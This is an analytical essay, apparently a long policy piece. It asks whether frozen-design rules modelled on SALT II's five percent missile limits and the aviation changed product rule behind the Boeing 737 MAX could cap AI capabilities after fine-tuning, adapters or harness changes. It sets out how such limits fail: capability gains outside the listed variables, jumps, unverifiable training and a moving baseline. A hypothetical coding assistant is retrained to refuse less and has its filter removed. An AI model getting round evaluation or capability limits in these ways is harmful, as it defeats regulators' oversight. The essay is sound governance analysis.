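# Whether frozen-design rules can limit new capabilities when AI models are updated or fine-tuned

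## What a frozen-design rule is, and how AI models change after testing

A frozen-design rule lets a product stay in use, or avoid a new review, as long as its design stays within stated limits of an already tested version, called the baseline. Inspectors measure later changes against the baseline. "Frozen-design rule" is a descriptive phrase with no settled meaning in law or engineering. Rules of this type exist under other names in arms control, aircraft certification and medical device regulation.

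SALT II, the missile treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, contains a simple frozen-design rule. Under the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a side that modernises or replaces a missile silo may not increase its original internal volume by more than 32 percent, though it may make the silo wider or deeper within that limit. Presumably the negotiators worried less about the silos than about the missiles that larger silos could hold, but silos are easier to measure. Anyone who writes a frozen-design rule similarly assumes that restricting the design will restrict what the product can do.

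Developers keep updating AI models after release, and many of those updates leave most of the design unchanged. Whether a frozen-design rule can limit new capabilities therefore depends on which parts of a model an update changes.

### How developers build and change a model

Current AI models are networks of simple processing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights, which determine the model's output for a given input. The architecture is the structure that holds the weights, and developers choose it before training starts. Most leading models use some version of the transformer architecture.

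The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or tasks, for instance a large collection of X-ray images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour attempts that score well. Both methods change the weights and normally leave the architecture unchanged. Throughout development, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

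*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. The developer leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, which the system loads alongside them. An inspector who compared the base weights before and after would find no difference.

The harness, or scaffolding, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A developer can rewrite the harness in an afternoon without training anything.

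The name of a training stage is a poor guide to how much that stage changes a model. *Article II*, which defines terms for a draft AI treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect as post-training, however large the run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A rule that treated pre-training as the design and everything afterwards as maintenance would miss much of this progress.

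### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing means that the developer stops changing the weights, so the model learns nothing from its users, and evaluators test the same model that customers will get. A model that learned while in use would not fit this sequence.

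Suppose a government institute tests a model and writes a report about it, and the company then releases that model. The report is informative about the product because the tested and released models are identical. Once the company fine-tunes the model and ships the result, the report describes a model that customers no longer use, so the evaluators have to test again. Outsiders may not know when this happens, since companies disclose little about how often they update. They can't tell from the product's name either. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns researchers that "ChatGPT" does not identify what they tested, and asks them to record the exact model or snapshot.

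*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that when evaluators retest a system, they can often reuse their task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the tested build "changes materially". A revised prompt or a new index of documents can also make new evidence necessary. It is difficult to decide which changes are material, and a frozen-design rule is an attempt to define them in advance.

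The closest thing to such a rule in the AI literature is probably the "drift bound", which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suggests for models that keep learning. A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state or be evaluated again. The essay describes this and its other proposals as not fully developed, and it does not specify what the distance should measure.

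### Capability, inclination and safeguards

An update can change three different things about a model, and a test that looks only at its ordinary answers will mix them up.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to make it perform well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation produces a score that understates the model's capability.

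Inclination is what a model tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call these tendencies propensities. Their example is a system that could assign staff to tasks optimally but doesn't, because it favours one gender or age group. They built tests for traits such as risk aversion, where both too much and too little hurt performance, and pushed six families of language models towards more or less of each trait. Capability and propensity together predicted the models' success better than either did alone.

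Safeguards are the parts of the surrounding system that control what gets through, such as a filter that blocks or rewrites an answer. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that filters can make a deployed system behave quite differently from the same model on its own.

The Oxford essay's imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, shows how an update can change each of them. If the developer fine-tunes CodeBot on conversations with security researchers and it becomes better at exploiting software flaws, its capability has changed. If the developer instead trains it to please users, and most users who argue with a refusal have honest reasons, CodeBot learns to refuse less. This changes only its inclination, because its knowledge of malware stays the same. The operator could also switch off the filter that used to catch malware in CodeBot's output, which would leave its weights, capability and inclination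 unchanged.

All three updates could lead to more malware and so matter for safety, but only the first adds a new capability. Scores can mislead in either direction. Cesarano and Monperrus recount a well-known case from 2023 in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months. The model's behaviour had clearly changed, but the score alone doesn't show whether GPT-4 had lost an ability or merely answered differently.

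### Four conditions for limiting capability

The question can now take an exact form. Let *d* stand for the design variables that a rule lists, and let *C* be the model's capability, which depends on *d*. The tested design is *d₀*. The rule permits any design within a distance *e* of *d₀*. It limits *C* only if four conditions hold:

1. The list *d* includes every variable that moves *C*.
2. *C* changes little within the distance *e*.
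3. Someone can check whether a given model complies.
4. The baseline *d₀* stays fixed.

The rule's purpose is to cap *C* for every permitted design. If *C* can rise by at most *L* for each unit of distance, that cap is *C(d₀)* + *L* × *e*.

Suppose, as a toy example, that a model's design has one variable, *x*, and that the model solves 0.4*x* out of 100 hard tasks. The tested version has *x* = 100 and solves 40. The rule allows *x* to change by five percent, so a permitted version can have *x* = 105 at most and solve 42 tasks. When all four conditions hold, as they do here, the rule limits the gain to two tasks.

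The first condition fails if the score also depends on how long the model may work on each task and hours are not on the list. If every extra hour adds 10 solved tasks, a user who leaves *x* unchanged but grants three extra hours gets 70. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains". Their examples include extra computation at the time of use, better surrounding software, fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They also consider the fair objection that many of the most striking results with added software used models at or near the frontier, so the underlying model still limits what the additions can achieve.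 Freezing the model therefore has some use, but the ceiling it gives depends on what people later build around it.

The second condition fails if ability arrives in a jump. Suppose the score rises by an extra 30 tasks once *x* reaches 104. A version at 105 still complies with the five percent rule but solves 72. There is decent evidence, although from small models, that tiny differences in training can have large effects. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained nine language models to detect false answers, each with four amounts of data, and repeated each of the 36 recipes 59 times. Within a recipe they varied only the random seed, the number that governs chance elements such as the order of the examples. For one recipe most runs scored about 0.97, yet about one in five fell below the required level and several did no better than guessing. A rule that measured change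 by recipe would find no difference between the good runs and the failed ones. These were failures, though, and a rule meant to limit capability has to prevent jumps upwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers more relevant evidence, noting that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model. This kind of copying does not directly advance the frontier, but it can raise a weaker model far above its own baseline.

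Checking is the third condition. If the inspector's instrument can be wrong by 20 units, a developer can build at 125, show a reading of 105 and ship a model that solves 50 tasks. With no instrument, there is no ceiling. Software is harder to check than missile silos because, as BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* observes, an update can change what a system does without visibly changing the hardware. Some checks on AI models are still easy. Anyone who holds the weights can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to see whether the file has changed. But Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the hash doesn't show how the developer produced the file. Repeating the training doesn't show this either, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. So an inspector with access can verify that the weights are the tested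 ones far more easily than that the developer used only the approved data.

A moving baseline defeats the rule even when everyone complies. If each approved version becomes the starting point for the next five percent increase, then after ten updates *x* is about 163 and the model solves 65 tasks, though no single step broke the limit. The silo clause in SALT II avoids this by measuring from the *original* volume. With AI models, the baseline can also disappear. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a company that sells access over the internet can replace the checkpoint behind its service on its own authority and stop offering the old one. Customers then have nothing to compare the new version against.

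### What a rule for AI could freeze

Rule-writers can choose among several things to freeze, but each choice leaves something else that can change. The table pairs each option with the cases that test it.

| What the rule freezes | What can still change | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The weights, through any further training | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek |
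| Training data | Whatever users add later, by fine-tuning or in a prompt | Deep Ignorance, an experiment in leaving dangerous material out of training |
| Size of the update | Which abilities the update affects | SALT II's five percent limit on missile modifications; the retest triggers of Anthropic, the developer of Claude; the EU's one-third rule |
| Weights | The harness and the computation at the time of use | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles |
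| Measured performance | Anything the tests do not measure | OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o |

Two other cases do not fit in any single row. In the Boeing 737 MAX, new software went into an airframe that regulators already knew well. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss for anyone to download, so no rule on the developer could keep them fixed afterward. Before release, the company instead tried to find and test the worst version that fine-tuning could produce.

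## The SALT II missile treaty: a five percent limit on modifications

The silo clause in SALT II supported a broader rule about the missiles themselves. Article IV(9) prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from flight-testing or deploying new types of intercontinental ballistic missile (land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres). Each country was allowed one exception, a new type of "light" missile. Every other missile had to belong to a type that had flown by 1 May 1979.

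SALT II still allowed modernisation, so the negotiators had to decide how much engineers could change an old missile before it counted as a new one. The agreed statements accompanying the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), use six features to make that distinction.

| Feature | Meaning | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Rocket sections that burn one after another and drop away | None |
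| Propellant of each stage | Liquid or solid fuel | None |
| Length | The missile from end to end | 5 percent |
| Largest diameter | The missile at its widest point | 5 percent |
| Launch-weight | The fully loaded missile at launch | 5 percent |
| Throw-weight | The warheads in their re-entry casings, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and decoys or other aids for getting past defences | 5 percent |

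A missile that exceeded the limit on any one feature counted as new. The limit covered decreases as well as increases, so a missile that became more than five percent lighter could also count as new, unless it lost the weight by carrying fewer warheads or decoys.

The treaty also froze the design of the one new missile type it permitted, but only after a testing period. Engineers could adjust the missile's size and weight during its first 25 test launches, or until deployment if that came sooner. Its size and weight at that point became the baseline for another five percent limit.

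### Why size and weight mattered

Throw-weight is roughly a missile's payload, and a heavier payload needs a bigger rocket. Soviet missiles were unusually large, which worried American officials once both countries learned to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), noted that the Soviet SS-18 could deliver eight to ten warheads and so might destroy several American missiles in their silos. Five percent more throw-weight would give a ten-warhead missile room for only half another warhead. So for payload, the rule met the condition that small design changes have small effects.

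A country could get around a weight limit by fitting more, smaller warheads, so the treaty also restricted the number and weight of warheads. Neither country could put more warheads on an existing missile type than that type had carried in tests by the cut-off date. The maximum was ten for the SS-18 and seven for the American Minuteman III, although the United States had deployed the Minuteman with no more than three and promised not to exceed that number. Nor could either country fit a multiple-warhead missile with lighter warheads than it had already tested on that type. During a test, a missile could not perform more release manoeuvres than its permitted number of warheads, even if it released nothing.

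The limit on silo growth was a further obstacle. A silo's volume could grow by no more than 32 percent from what it was on 26 May 1972, or on the day the silo became operational if that was later.

Still, the rule was weaker than the American negotiators had wanted. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types, which the Soviet government refused. The two sides compromised on one new type each, which left the United States free to build the MX, a large missile it had already planned. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American negotiating team, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality his government had hoped for.

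### The SS-25 dispute

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments said they would observe it anyway. In the secret White House directive *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), President Ronald Reagan treated the Soviet obligations as legal before 1981 and as political commitments from 1982. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would stop observing it, and that November the US Air Force deployed a bomber that put the country over one of the treaty's numerical limits. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, Reagan gave Soviet violations as his main reason for the decision. The SS-25 missile came first on his list of SALT II violations.

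The Soviet Union began testing a missile known in the West as the SS-24 in 1982 and declared it as the one permitted new type. A State Department summary dates the first test of the SS-25, a small, truck-mounted solid-fuel missile with one warhead, to February 1983. The American government called the SS-25 a forbidden second new type, while the Soviet government called it a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. In a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, the Soviet government denied that a second new type existed and accused Reagan of passing off an old missile as a new one.

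The American case relied mainly on throw-weight. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the SS-25 had 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13, ten times the permitted increase. Gertz (1986) reported that American intelligence had concluded from more than 20 flight tests that the SS-25 was "a completely different missile".

Reagan's 1985 directive also argued that the SS-25 would violate the treaty even if it were an old type. Another clause required the warhead on an old type of single-warhead missile to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight, presumably to stop either country from leaving room for a second warhead and installing it later. The directive found that the SS-25 did not meet this requirement. Two years later, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* predicted flight tests of a new SS-25 version that might carry several warheads.

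Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. Both errors would exaggerate the increase in throw-weight. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, Soviet officials also complained that the United States was planning two new missiles of its own, the MX and the Midgetman. American officials answered that the Midgetman was still far from a flight test, and the treaty prohibited only testing and deployment.

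Some American observers thought each government's case had some merit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) accused the Soviet Union of exploiting loopholes with the SS-25 but considered the administration's charges overblown. *SALT Shakers*, a press article about the dispute, found "a grain of plausibility" in each of the Soviet justifications.

The disagreement was hard to settle because the Americans had to estimate the crucial numbers from a distance. SALT II did not provide for inspectors, so each country relied on its own satellites, radars and listening posts, and promised not to interfere with the other's. The United States tracked Soviet test flights and intercepted telemetry, the performance data that a test missile radios to earth, usually over 40 to 60 channels.

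These methods were not precise enough for a five percent rule. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical assessment of the treaty, says that American estimates of the volumes of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by around ten percent. It adds that US intelligence needed about two years after the first flight of an earlier missile, the SS-19, to estimate its size and throw-weight with confidence. That was before Soviet engineers began encrypting telemetry on a large scale. By 1986 American officials were saying that encryption was heaviest on the SS-25 itself. The treaty banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and negotiators admitted that deciding when it did was a "judgment call". Earle suspected that the Soviet Union had increased its encryption because the United States had made clear that it would not ratify the treaty.

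A ten percent error in the estimates would not make the Soviet claim true, though. Suppose American analysts put the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150. If the true values were 110 and 135, the increase would still be 23 percent. To bring it down to five percent, both estimates would have to be wrong by about 18 percent in opposite directions. That is possible, especially since the ten percent figure was for volume and throw-weight may have been less certain. But the American position on this missile looks considerably stronger than the Soviet one. If a missile had grown by only seven or eight percent, nobody outside the Soviet Union could have been confident that it exceeded the limit.

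The dispute also exposed a gap in the baseline. The cut-off date never moved, so the baseline was fixed in that respect, as the condition requires, but the two governments never agreed on what the old missiles weighed. Their shared data base counted launchers and bombers by category and did not list the SS-13's throw-weight. They were more careful about future missiles, and required the permitted new type to show consistent measurements over twelve launches before its baseline was set. A similar record for the old missiles would have left Akhromeyev much less to dispute.

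### Accuracy, which the rule left out

Even perfect measurement of all six features would not have captured accuracy, one of a missile's most important characteristics. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable (or "miss distance" for short), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads fall.

A standard measure of a warhead's lethality against a hardened target such as a silo is

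*K* = *Y*^(2/3) / *M*²

where *Y* is the explosive yield in megatons and *M* is the miss distance in nautical miles. The area that a blast can destroy grows more slowly than its yield, hence the power of 2/3. The area over which warheads scatter grows with the square of the miss distance. *K* compares the two areas.

A one-megaton warhead with a miss distance of 0.2 nautical miles, about 1,200 feet, has a *K* of 25. Halving the miss distance raises *K* to 100. The same gain from a bigger explosion would require eight times the yield. If yield grows in proportion to weight, the five percent increase in throw-weight that SALT II allowed would raise *K* by about three percent.

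Halving a weapon's miss distance greatly raises its chance of destroying a silo, though the chance can't quadruple if it starts near one half. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that a reliable one-megaton weapon with a miss distance of 1,200 feet had less than a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, and that the chance was almost 90 percent at 600 feet. Halving the miss distance quadruples *K*, which in the usual model raises the silo's chance of survival to the fourth power, so a 57 percent chance of survival becomes about 11 percent.

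Greater accuracy could turn a full Soviet attack from a bad gamble into one that American planners feared. The budget office estimated that Soviet missiles with miss distances of 1,200 to 1,500 feet could destroy roughly 40 to 60 percent of America's land-based missiles. With miss distances of 600 feet and two warheads assigned to each silo, they might destroy more than 90 percent. More than a year before the signing, the office predicted that a SALT II agreement would not significantly constrain the Soviet modernisation programme.

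Soviet engineers improved accuracy without building visibly different missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Pavel Podvig, 2008) describes upgraded versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 whose frames hardly changed. Soviet planners put their miss distances at 350 to 400 metres, which was an improvement but much less accurate than American intelligence had believed. These upgrades are an imperfect test of the five percent rule, because at least some of the improved missiles had flown before the cut-off date. But they show that accuracy can change while the features listed in the treaty barely change.

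The Minuteman III is another example, although it involves yield as well as accuracy. The budget office's projections for the mid-1980s included an option to fit the missile with a new warhead, the MK-12A, which would raise the yield from 0.17 to 0.35 megatons and was expected to reduce the miss distance from 700 to 600 feet. Together these changes would multiply *K* by about 2.2 on the same missile, still carrying three warheads. Yield was not on the treaty's list either, and the weight limits restrained it only indirectly.

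Guidance can also depend on details that satellites cannot photograph. When the US Air Force later tested a replacement guidance system for the Minuteman III, it traced part of an unexpected loss of accuracy to software that truncated numbers instead of rounding them.

The definition of a new type also omitted mobility. A protocol to the treaty, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, banned the deployment of mobile launchers for a limited period, but the five percent rule did not cover them. Putting the SS-25 on a truck made it much harder to destroy than a missile in a silo, whatever its throw-weight.

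If the aim was to limit a missile's ability to destroy silos, SALT II failed the condition that the list include every variable that matters, because it left out accuracy. It did better as a limit on payload. The negotiators may have had little choice, since adding accuracy would have made the rule harder to check. Accuracy is hard to measure even for a missile's owner. The budget office pointed out that high confidence in a miss distance would require many test flights, repeated after each change to the guidance system. An outside observer would find it even harder to measure, particularly if the telemetry was encrypted.

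Opponents of the MX suggested restraining accuracy less directly, through strict limits on the number of missile flight tests, which outsiders can count. A country could still have designed better guidance under such a limit, but its generals would have had less reason to trust it in a war. SALT II required advance notice of some launches but did not limit how many tests either country could conduct.

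## The Boeing 737 MAX: software inside a certified aircraft

Civil aviation should suit a frozen-design rule better than arms control does. American analysts had to judge Soviet missiles from a distance, whereas an aviation regulator can visit the factory, read the test data and fly the aircraft. The manufacturer also has to cooperate, because it can't sell the aircraft without approval. The Boeing 737 MAX went through this kind of review with new flight-control software, which later contributed to two crashes. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* puts the death toll at 346.

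### Type certification and the changed product rule

A type certificate is a government's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one after the manufacturer shows, through tests and analysis, that the design meets a list of safety standards called its certification basis. Many of these standards are specific. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify AI models in a similar way, cites one that requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has a feature that the standards do not cover, the FAA adds special conditions; the Airbus A380 had 32.

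Regulators tighten standards over time, while manufacturers keep modifying old designs. The changed product rule determines which edition of the standards a modified aircraft must meet. The American rule is section 21.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the European one is point 21.A.101. Both use the certified design as the baseline. *Annex I to ED Decision 2017/024/R* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes three classes of change.

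| Class of change | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | The change is so extensive that most of the earlier evidence of compliance no longer applies | The manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate |
| Significant | The general configuration or the principles of construction change, or the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold | The change and the areas it affects must meet the latest standards, unless these would add little safety or be impractical |
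| Not significant | The change meets neither of the other tests | The manufacturer may use older standards if they are adequate, but none older than the baseline's |

Areas that the change does not affect can keep their existing standards.

The rule provides some protection against a moving baseline. In EASA's example, a manufacturer that has raised an aircraft's weight by 4 percent and then 3 percent asks for another 5 percent. The regulator must treat the request as an increase of about 12 percent. The count restarts only when the manufacturer brings the affected area up to newer standards.

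The changed product rule lets a manufacturer change an aircraft as much as it likes if it accepts the corresponding review, whereas the missile treaty set a five percent limit. Even a change classed as "not significant" is reviewed. An industry witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the applicant must still demonstrate compliance with every requirement. The classification affects which edition of a requirement applies.

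### How MCAS grew during development

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. The MAX is the fourth generation of the aircraft. Boeing applied for its approval in June 2012, and the FAA granted it in March 2017 by amending the existing type certificate, so the MAX was legally a changed 737.

After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The rest of this section draws mainly on their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

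The MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier versions. MCAS was a function in the flight control computer that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

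Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed windup turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. It later modified the software for low speeds, where the MAX's nose tended to rise at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabiliser further to have the same effect. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

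The reviewers found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard analyses as MCAS changed, had not adequately rechecked its assumptions, and had not identified how much extra work the new version might create for pilots. Nobody marked pilots' responses to MCAS as needing special attention, so nobody designed tests of them. Boeing also never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so evaluators had to piece it together from separate submissions.

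The FAA had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, and some of its own engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. The reviewers concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate, though they did not object in principle to delegation, which is common around the world. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

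Lion Air Flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Nine days later, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved on its own. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

Investigators suspected that a single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated an approaching stall, and that MCAS had responded by pushing the nose down. The first safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) were MCAS's reliance on one angle-of-attack sensor, its repeated commands after resetting, and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing's analysis had assumed that pilots would react immediately to heavy forces on the controls by readjusting the stabiliser, but the crews on the two flights did not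 respond as assumed.

### What the rule caught and what it missed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review determined that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a changed version of an existing aircraft. The reviewers considered the rule effective for separate, well-defined changes, but thought it did not adequately address how changes accumulate, how systems interact, or how people respond to them.

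The angle-of-attack sensors are the best example of the problem. The rule covers each change and the areas affected by the change. Boeing had left the sensors as they were on the previous generation, and MCAS had no effect on them, so they fell outside the rule. But the sensors strongly affected MCAS, and a part that had been acceptable for years became much more dangerous once new software relied on it. The reviewers recommended that regulators also examine "areas affecting a change".

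In terms of the four conditions, the list of variables was incomplete, especially for software. The FAA's guidance on which changes require a new type certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes to software, or to the flight crew's role, as substantial. Boeing could therefore give MCAS much more power over the aircraft without bringing the MAX closer to a full new review.

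The condition that small changes have small effects also failed. The reviewers distinguished complicated systems, in which effects are proportionate to their causes, from complex ones, in which small causes can have very large effects. They thought the aircraft alone might be complicated, but that the aircraft and its crew together were complex. Engineers who analysed each subsystem separately were unlikely to discover how a faulty sensor, software that kept activating and a surprised crew would interact at low altitude.

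A stricter classification might not have prevented the crashes. If the FAA had required a new type certificate, Boeing would have had to meet modern standards across more of the aircraft, including newer ones on how systems work together. But the assumption that pilots would react quickly came from then-current FAA guidance, so Boeing could have relied on it for a completely new aircraft too. The FAA needed to improve its tests as well as its rules for when to require them.

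The case is only an analogy for AI capability. Regulators use the changed product rule to keep aircraft safe, not to limit what aircraft can do. The MAX also had new engines, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of adding new software to an existing design. Still, the expansion of MCAS is a fairly close parallel to an AI update that gives an approved system new capabilities, and it happened under a regulator with far more access than most AI evaluators have.

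### Reform since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. In response to Section 117, the FAA convened an international group of regulators, whose proposals appeared in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). In April 2024, the agency chartered a rulemaking committee to consider these proposals and whether the Changed Product Rule needed amending.

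The committee made 14 recommendations in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) and asked for more time on some of its tasks. The FAA then asked it for clearer definitions, among other things. The committee replied in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), dated 8 July 2026. By then, more than seven years after the first crash, experts were still debating what "substantial change" should mean.

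Two of the addendum's proposals would address weaknesses that the MAX exposed. Manufacturers would have to identify the areas affected by a change repeatedly as a project develops, which should make it harder for a function to grow after engineers have finished analysing it. The FAA would also compare the finished product with a defined reference design when deciding whether an aircraft needs a new certificate. The current wording refers to the extent of the "proposed change", so a manufacturer can more easily direct attention to the latest change and away from the accumulated changes.

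The proposals do less to address software changes. The current regulation requires a new type certificate when a change in "design, power, thrust, or weight" is extensive enough. The committee confirmed that a change in only one of these should not count as substantial, and design is the only one that could cover software. If the FAA adopts the committee's approach, it seems a manufacturer could rewrite all of an aircraft's software without needing a new type certificate, provided its power, thrust and weight stayed the same. The change could still count as significant and make newer standards apply.

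### Why software is harder to freeze than hardware

The computer scientist David Parnas gave the classic explanation in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), which he wrote after resigning from an advisory panel on computing for President Reagan's planned missile shield. Engineers can usually describe a physical product with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. They can therefore test it at a few points and make reasonable assumptions about the points in between. For example, if a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, they can assume it will hold 15.

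Software offers no such assurance. A program can give the right answer for 10 and for 20 but crash at 15 if a programmer made a mistake in a special case for 15. One mistyped character can disable the whole program. Programs also have too many possible states to test them all, and they lack the repetitive structure that makes large digital circuits easier to check. A rule that permits only small changes assumes that small changes have small effects, which Parnas said is not true of software.

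Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined what testing can establish about a program in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, and an assessor has no other reason to trust it. On their analysis, the probability that it will survive another *t* hours is about

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Aviation requires its most critical functions to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show by testing alone that the program meets that standard, engineers would have to run it for roughly a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

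Even a fix to the program can introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor of a safety-critical program would treat the altered version as a new one and count only the hours since the last change. If the developer patches the program at hour 1,000, *t₀* falls back to zero. That is probably too pessimistic for most patches, since the earlier hours are still evidence about the parts that stayed the same. But it is hard to prove which parts those are, and an unchanged part can take on a new role, as the angle-of-attack sensors did.

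Software also spreads differently from hardware. A country that improves a missile has to build each new one, test it in the open and deploy it, while a company can copy a program at almost no cost and send it to every customer overnight, with no outward sign that anything has changed. Metal parts wear out at different times, which gives an airline some warning, but every aircraft with the same software has the same flaw from the first day.

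Physical systems, like software, can fail abruptly. A column carries more and more weight and then buckles, and in a stall, which MCAS was meant to help pilots avoid, lift drops suddenly after rising smoothly. Engineers find these thresholds and keep systems well away from them. Software engineers divide a program into parts, restrict how the parts can affect each other, and verify each one against a written specification. A change to one part then leaves most of the evidence about the others valid. The 737 partly follows this approach, with a separate fault-tolerant computer system for each digital flight-control function and only loose connections between these systems.

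The MAX shows one limit of the method. Separate computers do not have separate effects when they act on the same aircraft and the same two pilots. Still, the reply is strong where engineers have followed the method carefully, and it explains why airliners full of software are so safe.

This approach is much harder to apply to neural networks. Training produces a model's abilities together, not as separate parts, and the same weights can contribute to translation, chemistry and programming. Fine-tuning a model on one subject therefore usually changes weights that it uses for others. Even an adapter stored in its own file enters the calculation for every request. General-purpose models also have no specification listing what they should be able to do, so engineers can't verify a change against one.

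Small changes usually affect neural networks more gradually than they affect the programs Parnas had in mind. A tiny adjustment to the weights usually makes only a tiny difference to the probability of each word the model produces. But small improvements can add up over a long task. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right and succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, it will finish the task about 8 percent of the time. If an update raises its success at each step to 99 percent, it will finish about 61 percent of the time. An inspector who measured only single steps would report a gain of four percentage points and miss what a user who needed the whole task done would see as a new capability.

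This may also explain some of the disagreement about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models improve. *Certified Safe* treats them as a serious problem for regulators but notes that researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. The jumps may partly depend on what evaluators choose to measure. The dispute matters less for a frozen-design rule than it seems to, because people who use a model to do harm will care about whether it finishes the task.

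### A proposal to certify AI models like aircraft

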